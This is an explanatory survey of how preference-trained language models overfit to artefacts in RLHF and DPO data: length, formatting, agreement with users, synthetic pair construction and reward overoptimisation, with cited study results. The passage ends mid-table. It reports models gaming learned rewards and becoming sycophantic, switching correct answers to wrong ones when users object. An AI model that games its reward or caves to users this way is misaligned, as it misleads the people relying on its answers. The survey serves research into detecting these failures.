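# How preference-trained language models overfit to artefacts in their training data, and how researchers check for it

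## Preference data, the training methods that use it, and what overfitting means here

In the preference training stage, developers tune a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person or another model has marked one answer in each pair as better, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers of that kind. ChatGPT and Claude were both trained this way. The method's weakness is that each comparison records which answer was preferred but not why.

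In an invented example, the prompt is "At what temperature does water boil in La Paz?" One answer reads "At 100 °C." The other reads "At about 88 °C. La Paz lies some 3,600 metres above sea level, where the air pressure is lower, so water boils before it reaches 100 °C." A labeller picks the second. It is right and the first is wrong, but it is also about nine times as long, gives a reason, and contains more numbers. The label fits the rules "pick the accurate answer" and "pick the longer answer" equally well. A thousand more pairs will separate the two rules only if the longer answer is wrong in some of them.

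A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labeller may be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are answers. A reward model is trained on preference pairs to give any single answer a score. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which usually comes before preference training, trains a model to imitate example answers and involves no comparisons.

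### From comparisons to a trained model

The two standard methods share an assumption about where labels come from. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, every answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the long La Paz answer has a score of 2.0 and the short one 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the predicted chance that a labeller picks the long answer is σ(1.5), or about 82%. Adding ten to both scores would leave this chance unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

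Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three phases, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows. SFT comes first and gives a model that answers in roughly the right manner. Developers then sample pairs of answers from that model, have people label them, and fit a reward model by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. At a gap of 1.5 this loss is 0.20, and at a gap of 3 it is 0.05. It never reaches zero, so there is always a little to gain by widening the gap. In the last phase the policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise

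average r(answer) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref the starting model, normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. In practice developers subtract β log(π/π_ref) from each answer's score, so an answer that is twice as probable under the policy as under the starting model loses about 0.69β.

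The penalty exists because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on, and a policy that changes too much will produce answers unlike them. According to a theorem in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the best policy without a penalty puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, regardless of why that answer scored highly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, does away with the separate reward model. The penalised objective above has a solution in closed form: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for r gives the score in terms of the policy:

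r(answer) = β log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so the last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry gap. What remains is a loss that needs only the pair, the policy and the starting model:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

The implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), measures on a logarithmic scale how much more probable an answer has become since training began. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the long La Paz answer and halved that of the short one. With β at 0.1, their implicit rewards are about +0.07 and −0.07, and the gap of 0.14 gives a predicted preference of 53%. To reach 82%, the ratio between the two probabilities has to shift by a factor of more than three million. A shift that large is plausible because an answer's probability is a product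 over all its word pieces, so small changes in each can multiply into a large one.

Preference training is now one of several methods developers use after pretraining. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists it alongside SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and says its role is to train style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

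### Three failures that share a name

In textbook machine learning, overfitting means doing well on the training examples and worse on new examples from the same source. Researchers who write about preference training use the word, or similar terms, for at least three things: memorising individual pairs, learning a shortcut, and overoptimising a learned reward.

A reward model that has memorised the La Paz pair scores that pair correctly but does no better than chance on the same question about Quito. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, describes an early case of overfitting. Labellers ranked several answers to each prompt, and a ranking of four answers yields six closely related pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept the pairs from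 each prompt together in one training step. Anthropic's team, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), trained for only one pass to avoid overfitting.

A single comparison can make a model go wrong in this way. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) describes an example with three answers, where the first has a true score of 1 and the others have 0. The dataset compares the first answer with the second a thousand times and with the third once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the single comparison with the third answer has a 0.27 probability of favouring the third. If it does, the best fit puts the third answer's score infinitely far above the first's, because no other comparison contradicts that result.

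DPO is, if anything, more prone to this problem than RLHF. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a pair in which 80% of people would prefer A to B, but the few labels collected all favour A. The optimal policy then gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Many real datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a simplified setting in which no answer occurs in two pairs, that β can slow the approach to such a policy but can't change which policies minimise the loss. Some of these policies give almost no probability to the *chosen* answers either, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues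 suspect that RLHF suffers less because developers regularise their reward models, whose scores in practice stay far from infinite.

Memorisation shows up as higher accuracy on training pairs than on held-out pairs, or as a test loss that rises while the training loss falls. But a rising loss doesn't always mean that people will rate the model's outputs lower. The InstructGPT team found that the validation loss of their SFT models worsened after one pass through the data, but further passes still improved human ratings.

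A reward model can also learn a shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer. This rule works on new questions as long as the longer answers in the test data also happen to be the correct ones. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy task. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when position no longer indicated the shape.

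Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, ran a comparable test on a language model trained with DPO. Each pair compared two hotels, and price, distance and rating determined which was better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and a couple of other attributes had no bearing on the answer but tended to correlate with it in the training data. The model was right on 92% of new pairs from the same source. Accuracy fell to 74% when the experimenters suppressed the correlation and to 64% when they reversed it, which is a sign that the model had learned a shortcut. The benchmark is synthetic, so the result is clearer than it would be with real preference data, where the two kinds of attribute are hard to separate. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, name wordiness,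 an agreeable tone and sycophancy (siding with the user's view) among the suspected shortcuts in real data, and *DynaCF* (2026) adds formatting patterns, markers of confidence and template-like phrases.

One model can both learn a misleading general rule and memorise exceptions to it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of human preference data and compared its performance on each pair when the pair was in the training subset and when it wasn't. In one of their two datasets, the pairs that the model got right only after training on them were typically ones in which a very brief answer had won. This suggests that the model had learned to favour longer answers in general and had memorised the exceptions, though the analysis finds associations and doesn't establish causes. If that reading is right,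 accuracy on the training pairs won't reveal the preference for length, because the model has memorised the pairs that the preference would otherwise make it get wrong.

Overoptimisation happens after the reward model is finished, when the policy is trained against it. A reward model that slightly overrates length may still rank most pairs correctly in both training and test data. But training the policy favours whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model overrates, so the policy answers the La Paz question in four paragraphs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term for any case in which too much optimisation against a learned score hurts the true objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as the regime in which more learned reward strictly means less true reward. Under either definition, the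 learned score keeps rising while an independent measure, ideally fresh judgements by people, levels off and falls. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimisation there too, with GPT-4's verdicts as the independent measure.

Developers usually set aside a random share of the preference pairs for testing. This detects memorisation but not shortcuts or overoptimisation. Length and label are correlated in the test pairs just as they are in the training pairs, so a model that relies on length still scores well. The test answers also date from before the policy began to change, and an overoptimised policy writes very different ones. "Overfitting to artefacts" therefore nearly always refers to shortcuts, although in textbooks overfitting means memorisation.

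### What counts as an artefact

An artefact is a feature that predicts the label because of how the data was made, not because it makes an answer better. The usual test is invariance. A feature is an artefact if changing it while keeping the answer's quality fixed doesn't change which answer should be preferred. For example, adding "Great question!" to the start of the long La Paz answer and repeating the temperature at the end makes the answer longer and friendlier but no better, so the right preference between it and any other answer should stay the same.

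Much depends here on what "right" means. Moya and colleagues state the test as an assumption that human preferences stay the same when spurious features change and the causal ones don't. Taken literally, this is false of the cases they care about, since their own example of a source of artefacts is annotators who prefer longer or more formal answers at equal quality. They therefore call such features spurious "by design", meaning that labellers may well respond to them but they shouldn't govern how the model behaves in use. That seems the only workable reading, but it requires somebody to decide which preferences the labellers ought to have had.

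Some features are easy to classify as artefacts. Verhoeven and colleagues found reward models sensitive to which language model had written an answer and to which recruitment wave a labeller belonged to, and nobody thinks either one makes an answer better. Length and layout are harder to classify. Lambert treats style as much of the point of preference training, and gives the example of a question about how to sleep better. An early model replies with one sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark bedroom. A later one replies with headed lists of things to do tonight and habits to keep up, a rule of thumb, and a note on when to see a clinician. A labeller who prefers the second reply may like the lists or the extra advice, or may find the advice easier to locate. Removing the list markers but keeping every sentence would make the answer worse for a reader who skims, so the layout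 counts as quality for that reader, though not for someone listening to the answer through a speaker.

Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". This is hardly a problem with stars and moons, because people agree that the rule should be based on shape, but they disagree about whether lists should matter.

Some of the disagreement goes away when we look at the rule a reward model has learned instead of the feature it rewards. Wanting a list about sleep is no reason to want one about the boiling point of water, so people on either side can recognise that adding points for lists whatever the prompt is a mistake. Adding points only when a prompt calls for steps may be correct. How many points the model should add, and for which users, is still an open question, and any figure for "length bias" depends on someone's view of how much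 length the users wanted.

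## How artefacts enter comparisons judged by people

To collect a human comparison, somebody supplies a prompt, one or more models write two answers to it, and a rater picks one. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, use these steps to distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired answers tend to differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which answer raters pick. Raters don't influence the measurable preferences, so the conditions for an artefact can exist before anyone reads the pair.

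### Choosing the prompts and the answers

If both La Paz answers had been one line long, a reward model could not have learned anything about length from the label. Two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, show how much the choice of answers matters. Annotators for both had the same instruction, to start a conversation that touched on values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, and Movva and colleagues found that the pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, so those pairs differ more in topic and less in style. On arena websites, members of the public vote between answers from two models. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that the two answers differ in their use of bold or italics in 60% of arena pairs but only 2% of PRISM pairs, so a model can learn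 very little about bold type from PRISM.

The choice of prompts can produce an artefact even when every label is right. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowers an answer's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely reason. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts, so the annotators were probably marking answers down for straying from the question. A reward model trained on those labels may learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in reply to someone who asked about it.

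### What raters are asked, and what they can check

For its HH-RLHF dataset, Anthropic asked crowd-workers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Movva and colleagues found that these raters favoured direct advice over clarifying questions by 7 points and gave a 14-point penalty to answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected. Many of the deflections were presumably unhelpful, but a model trained on these labels may learn to sound certain whether or not it knows the answer.

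Raters also tolerate some odd content. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) estimates how long annotators spend on each word while they decide which answer is more helpful. In one example, the prompt is a request for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One answer tentatively suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentions mayonnaise and mustard, then claims that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. The annotator lingered on the weapon remark and still chose that answer. This is only one example, but careless skimming can't explain the choice.

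Factual errors are harder to spot. A rater who doesn't know how high La Paz is must either look it up or go by how the answer reads. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested raters who had no internet access. For each of 266 misconceptions, they paired an answer that corrected the user and explained why with one that agreed. To make the false answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 candidates per misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd-workers judged each pair. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so when they preferred a false answer, it was probably because they couldn't tell which answer was true rather than because they felt flattered.

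Anthropic trained the reward model behind Claude 2 partly on human labels. For 95% of the misconceptions tested, the model scored an answer that agreed with the misconception above one that corrected it without explanation. These corrections gave no further details, so a preference for detail could produce much the same result. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeing answer usually scored lower, though it still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

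### Length

By 2023, several teams had noticed that RLHF makes answers longer, and most attributed this to the reinforcement learning algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward was due to length. Of its three datasets, only WebGPT has labels from human raters. Stack's labels come from upvotes on a question-and-answer site, and RLCD's come from prompting a model to write one good and one bad answer.

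The team sorted answers from before and after reinforcement learning into buckets 20 tokens (word pieces) wide and compared rewards within each bucket. Training that improved answers of every length would raise rewards within the buckets. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and gains within buckets made up only 2% of the total gain in reward. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, but the share was still only 15% when training used a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model.

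Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a score that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Models trained this way beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for models trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may favour longer answers. But length alone can't explain all their choices, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text than the length-only training did, yet won just 48% of comparisons on WebGPT. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the trained model reached the target length by being more descriptive.

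Human raters favour longer answers only slightly. They preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also reports that chosen answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length, sentiment and politeness each have limited influence. The raters' weak preference for length was enough to produce a reward model whose scores on WebGPT had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

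### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in existing labels. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a logistic regression, which weights the features to estimate the probability that an answer was chosen. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effects were small, with each feature changing the probability by at most about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

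But agreeing with the user is often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI judge to rate how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The table gives this gap for three datasets and several kinds of claim.

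| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

For invalid moral claims, raters' preference for agreement shrinks in HH-RLHF and reverses slightly in Community Alignment, but among Chatbot Arena voters it is larger than for valid factual claims. It is therefore too broad to say that human raters reward flattery. Even where raters reward agreement for good reasons, a model may learn to agree with users who are wrong, because agreement predicts the label when most users in the dataset are right.

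### Formatting

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted formatting features in chosen and rejected answers. In a set of human arena votes, the chosen answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160, and the chosen ones more often had bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4, which judged two other datasets, generally showed the same preferences more strongly. It also favoured emojis and links, which the human voters did not.

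The human result is only a correlation, and it may arise because better models use more bold text. The team ran a stricter test on AI judges and reward models, but not on human raters. They took answers containing a given format, removed it, and checked which version the model preferred. A judge indifferent to the format would pick each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text in 89.5% of cases, the one with emojis in 86.75% and the one with a list in 75.75%. Reward models varied a good deal. One favoured bold text in 98% of pairs but had almost no preference for or against lists.

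Zhang and colleagues also measured how little biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and deleted every pair containing the format being tested. A reward model trained on the rest preferred bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51%. They then added pairs that were identical except for the format, with the formatted version always marked as chosen. Adding 0.7% more data this way, at most about 500 pairs, raised the figures to 88% for bold text and 77.5% for lists.

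This was easy because the added pairs differed only in format, and the deletions had removed every pair in which a formatted answer lost. Labels from real raters are much messier, so 0.7% isn't a threshold for ordinary human data. But the result shows that a small, consistent signal can be enough when no other pairs contradict it.

### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Movva and colleagues wanted to find features without naming them first, whereas each of these studies began with features the researchers already suspected. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then re-expresses each difference using about four active features out of 32. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature, and a second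 model checks whether the description fits other pairs. The researchers then use logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects the label, holding the difference in length constant.

On average, the features capture 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance at predicting labels. The analysis leaves out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths questions, and its findings are correlational. But the researchers point out that a model can learn a feature that didn't cause the raters' choices.

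Across seven datasets, many preferences depended on the source. Flippant jokes raise an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and in arena votes but lower it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters like an informal tone, which is what PRISM's raters dislike most. Reddit users favour answers that take a critical stance and dwell on harms, but Community Alignment's raters dislike them. The datasets conflict most over refusals. HH-RLHF raters prefer a model to deflect unethical requests, while in arena votes refusing lowers the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset.

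To test whether the refusal labels affected training, the team swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in up to 1,000 arena pairs where this feature was strongest. The swap raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Developers often pool preference datasets, so a model may be trained on contradictory preferences about jokes and refusals, with nothing in the data to indicate where each preference applies.

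### Whether these are real preferences

People may simply like long, formatted and agreeable answers, in which case the labels accurately record their preferences. This objection is at least partly right for some features. Arena voters who reject refusals probably do want the model to comply, so their labels reflect what they wanted even if a developer has good reasons to overrule them. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators differ from the majority in preferring paragraphs to bulleted lists, which looks like an ordinary difference in taste.

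Length is a harder case. Suppose that one rater values detail and another takes length as a sign of effort. Both choose the longer La Paz answer, so we can't tell them apart by the label. If the longer answer is padded with repetition, the first rater should stop preferring it and the second should like it even more. If two answers are equally long but one contains more useful information, only the first rater has a reason to prefer it. It would also help to vary the conditions, for example by giving raters more time, which should weaken a habit of judging by length but not a real preference for detail.

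Ordinary preference data rarely lets researchers separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. In 99.3% of the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the better one. Annotators later returned to compare the excellent outputs with new, longer versions of the weaker ones. *JudgmentBench* cautions that even this doesn't isolate length bias, because the longer versions may contain more useful analysis and rewriting them may have changed their quality in other ways.

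*When More Words Say Less* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which people choose between image descriptions that vary in both length and amount of information. The instructions warn them that a long description may contain less information than a short one. The warning helps to show what people value after reflection, but not how much they rely on length without a warning. Running the study with and without the warning would show how much it changes their choices.

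Some annotators may have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often form a preference on the spot, influenced by framing and context. Asking the same person again with the answers in the opposite order, or with the question reworded, would reveal some of these cases.

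## How artefacts enter synthetic comparisons

In synthetic preference data, a model writes the answers, labels them, or both. It appeals to developers largely because it costs less, since an AI judge can label a hundred thousand pairs without anyone recruiting raters. It can also be more consistent, because a developer can give one judge the same instructions for every pair, whereas different groups of people disagree about jokes and refusals. The exact instructions may not matter much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked medical answers with and without a list of criteria, and the two sets of rankings agreed on 91.5% of pairs.

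But a consistent judge also repeats its mistakes. Human raters disagree with one another, so their mistakes form a weaker pattern. Zhang and colleagues biased a reward model using data in which less than 1% of the pairs were consistently biased.

### Who writes each side

In the simplest recipe, a strong model writes every chosen answer and a weak one writes every rejected answer, so no judge is needed. Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *More is Less*, pairs GPT-4 with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model this way. Most of the labels are probably right, since GPT-4 usually gives the better answer, but each label also identifies exactly which model wrote the answer.

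A short calculation shows what a reward model would learn from such pairs. Let p_C(A) be the probability that the strong model writes answer A, and p_R(A) the probability that the weak one does. If we know only that each model wrote one of A and B, the chance that A is the strong model's answer is

p_C(A) p_R(B) / [ p_C(A) p_R(B) + p_C(B) p_R(A) ] = σ( ln[p_C(A)/p_R(A)] − ln[p_C(B)/p_R(B)] )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with ln(p_C/p_R) as the score. A perfectly fitted reward model would therefore score an answer by how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write it. If the strong model gives the right temperature for La Paz ten times as often as the weak one, that adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the score of a correct answer. An opening phrase that the strong model uses ten times as often adds the same amount.

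In a second method, several models answer each prompt and an AI judge or reward model picks the winner. UltraFeedback draws four answers per prompt from a pool of 17 models. The same model can win one comparison and lose the next, so the label no longer depends only on which model wrote the answer. But strong models win more often, so features typical of their answers still predict the label to some extent, and the judge's preferences now affect it too.

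A third recipe samples several answers from the model that will be trained. A reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is marked as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Because both answers come from the same model, most differences in house style disappear. The pairs still reflect the reward model's biases and anything that varies between samples, such as length or whether the model refuses. Using only the highest and lowest scores can exaggerate those biases. If the reward model slightly overrates bold text, for example, bold text will be more common among the top answers than among the rest.

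Developers also pair the model's own answer with a reference answer, written by a person or prepared from a source document. Reference answers often share a template that the model doesn't use, so the two answers can differ in style even when they agree on every fact.

### Similar benchmark scores, different safety

Wang and colleagues compared these recipes on six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model went through SFT and then DPO on pairs built from the same 10,000 prompts. They ran the comparison once with general prompts from UltraFeedback and once with prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

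With the general prompts, the choice of recipe changed any one model's average score across five benchmarks by at most two percentage points. Scores on individual benchmarks sometimes changed more. For one Mistral model, pairing GPT-4o's answers with the model's own gave scores of 50% on a truthfulness benchmark and 37% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 39% and 47% for the original dataset.

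The safety prompts produced much larger differences. To measure safety, the team gave each model requests for harmful content and had GPT-4o grade 100 answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the percentage of answers that received a 5, so lower is better. "Own" means the model being trained wrote the answer.

| Model | GPT-4o chosen, own rejected | Larger model chosen, own rejected | Pool of 11 models, ranked | Human-labelled | Own answers, ranked |
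|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53 | 47 | 25 | 22 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 50 | 30 | 27 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30 | 33 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52 | 62 | 5 | 25 | 3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 66 | 69 | 30 | 35 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66 | 68 | 39 | 41 | 29 |

Self-generated pairs did best on all six models, even against human-labelled pairs. This is the strongest result here in favour of synthetic data, but it doesn't show that a reward model labels better than people do. Other models wrote the answers in the human-labelled pairs, so the two kinds of pairs differ in who wrote the answers as well as who labelled them.

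With 100 answers and a single AI grader, a gap of three points, such as Qwen2's 27% versus 30%, could easily be chance. The gaps of 29 to 59 points between self-generated pairs and those with a stronger model's answer as chosen are too large to be chance. GPT-4o is also unlikely to have marked down models trained to imitate it, since AI judges tend to favour such models. The ranking of the other recipes is less certain, because on a second, keyword-based measure, the pool of 11 models did at least as well as self-generated pairs in every case, and the GPT-4o pairs matched self-generated ones on Llama 2.

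Wang and colleagues think GPT-4o, though a better teacher, produced a less safe model because the chosen and rejected answers in its pairs were too easy to tell apart. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few training steps on the GPT-4o pairs, but declined slowly on self-generated pairs. They also trained a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted features, to separate chosen answers from rejected ones. It scored nearly all chosen answers close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0 on the GPT-4o pairs, while the scores overlapped on self-generated pairs.

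Across models and recipes, the safest results came from moderately separable pairs. Wang and colleagues propose that a model can fit very separable pairs by learning surface style, while pairs that are very hard to separate may contain little consistent information about safety. This is plausible, but the recipes differ in more than separability, so the pattern could have another cause.

A better test would vary the difficulty of the pairs within one dataset. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) come close to this in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They use a preference-trained model to compute each pair's implicit-reward gap, then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, which are the hardest. This beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases, across one human-labelled dataset and three synthetic ones. The result supports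 the idea that easy pairs add little. However, the hardest pairs worked best, rather than the moderately hard ones, and the researchers aimed to save data, not to remove artefacts.

Wang and colleagues did not identify the shortcut either. They took pairs in which a human-preferred answer from the original dataset beat the model's own answer, which gave a failure rate of 51%. Matching the average length of the two sides changed the rate to 49%, removing leftover formatting such as speaker labels and list symbols changed it to 60%, and keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt changed it to 53%. With 100 answers, none of these changes is clearly distinguishable from chance. The shortcut may depend on several features at once, or on one that nobody tested.

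The explanation may also not involve a shortcut. The models had just gone through SFT on safety data, so many of their own answers were presumably acceptable. Pairing those answers with GPT-4o's answers labels all of the models' answers as rejected, so training makes the models less likely to give them, including the acceptable ones.

### When the rejected answer is right

This second explanation is easier to test on factual questions, where a judge can check whether the rejected answer was wrong. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, trained models on documents containing new facts and then used DPO to help them recall those facts. The chosen answer was a gold answer prepared from the source, and the rejected one was the model's own attempt at the same question. This was meant to suppress mistakes, but an AI judge found the model's answer factually correct in about two-thirds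 of the pairs built for QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and in 85% of those for AToKE, which tests facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer played for.

When both answers in a preference pair are correct, they differ mainly in style, so style is mostly what DPO learns. In the multiple-choice pairs for QuALITY, gold answers averaged 61 words and the model's own averaged 135, and the model's answer was longer in 98% of pairs. Plain DPO shortened the model's answers on the benchmark from 28 words to 15 and didn't reliably improve accuracy in any setting tested. On AToKE, it reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%.

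That second result was for a Llama model. Accuracy fell by 36 points with Qwen3, where 87% of the rejected answers were correct, but by only 1 point with a Gemma model, where 27% were correct. The drop was larger when more of the rejected answers were correct, as we would expect if training against correct answers caused it.

Yamamoto and Kawahara keep the pairs whose rejected answer is correct and swap their labels, because discarding them would leave the same difference in style in the remaining pairs. If p is the share of pairs in which the rejected answer is wrong, each swapped pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p). For example, if 100 of 300 rejected answers are wrong, the weight is 0.5 and the push towards gold-answer style is 100 − 200 × 0.5 = 0, while the factual differences in the 100 unswapped pairs still count. The calculation assumes that the style gap is the same in every pair, and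 the cancellation is guaranteed only at the start of training.

| Training | QuALITY accuracy | AToKE accuracy (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Plain DPO | 56.0% | 73.8% |
| Style-Debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

The QuALITY figures for both DPO methods are from the best checkpoint at the same learning rate. Three runs of the new method averaged 58.6%, and all three beat the model trained only on documents. A method that corrects for length alone reached 57.3%, so length seems to account for only part of the problem.

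The name "debiased" isn't fully accurate, though, because swapping most of the labels rewards the model's own long-winded style. Answers on QuALITY grew from 28 words to 200, and by the end of training, 14% of them repeated text until they hit the length limit. The longer answers may account for some of the gain, because the model recalls the story in them before choosing an option. But length can't explain all of it, since the Gemma model's accuracy on AToKE rose from 68% to 92% while its answers still averaged 10 words. An AI judge both sorted the training pairs and scored the AToKE answers, and nobody checked its verdicts by hand.

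### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

Checking answers one pair at a time misses differences that appear only across the whole dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports such a difference in the preference data for OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published that data and the checkpoints from each stage of training. In 125,000 of the pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, which is about one-fiftieth of the size. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 selected answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations.

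To measure sycophancy, the researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, a simulated user objected, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook gave a different answer. The sycophancy rate is how often the model then switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 objections. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. It barely changed after later reinforcement learning.

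Almost none of the preference pairs resemble this test. Only 11 involve a user correcting a fact, and in those both answers comply with the correction. An AI judge found that chosen answers agreed with the user's stance less often than rejected ones, 5.9% against 6.4%. When only one answer endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time. In human data such as HH-RLHF, by contrast, raters visibly favoured agreement.

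Blank and colleagues therefore looked at the models, which they call teachers, that wrote the answers. They kept the prompts and trained the same starting model on answers from 15 pairs of teachers. The table gives some of their results, with each teacher's own sycophancy rate in brackets. The starting model's rate was 12.5%.

| Teacher for chosen answers | Teacher for rejected answers | Trained model's sycophancy rate |
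|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-3B (26.3%) | 13.8% |
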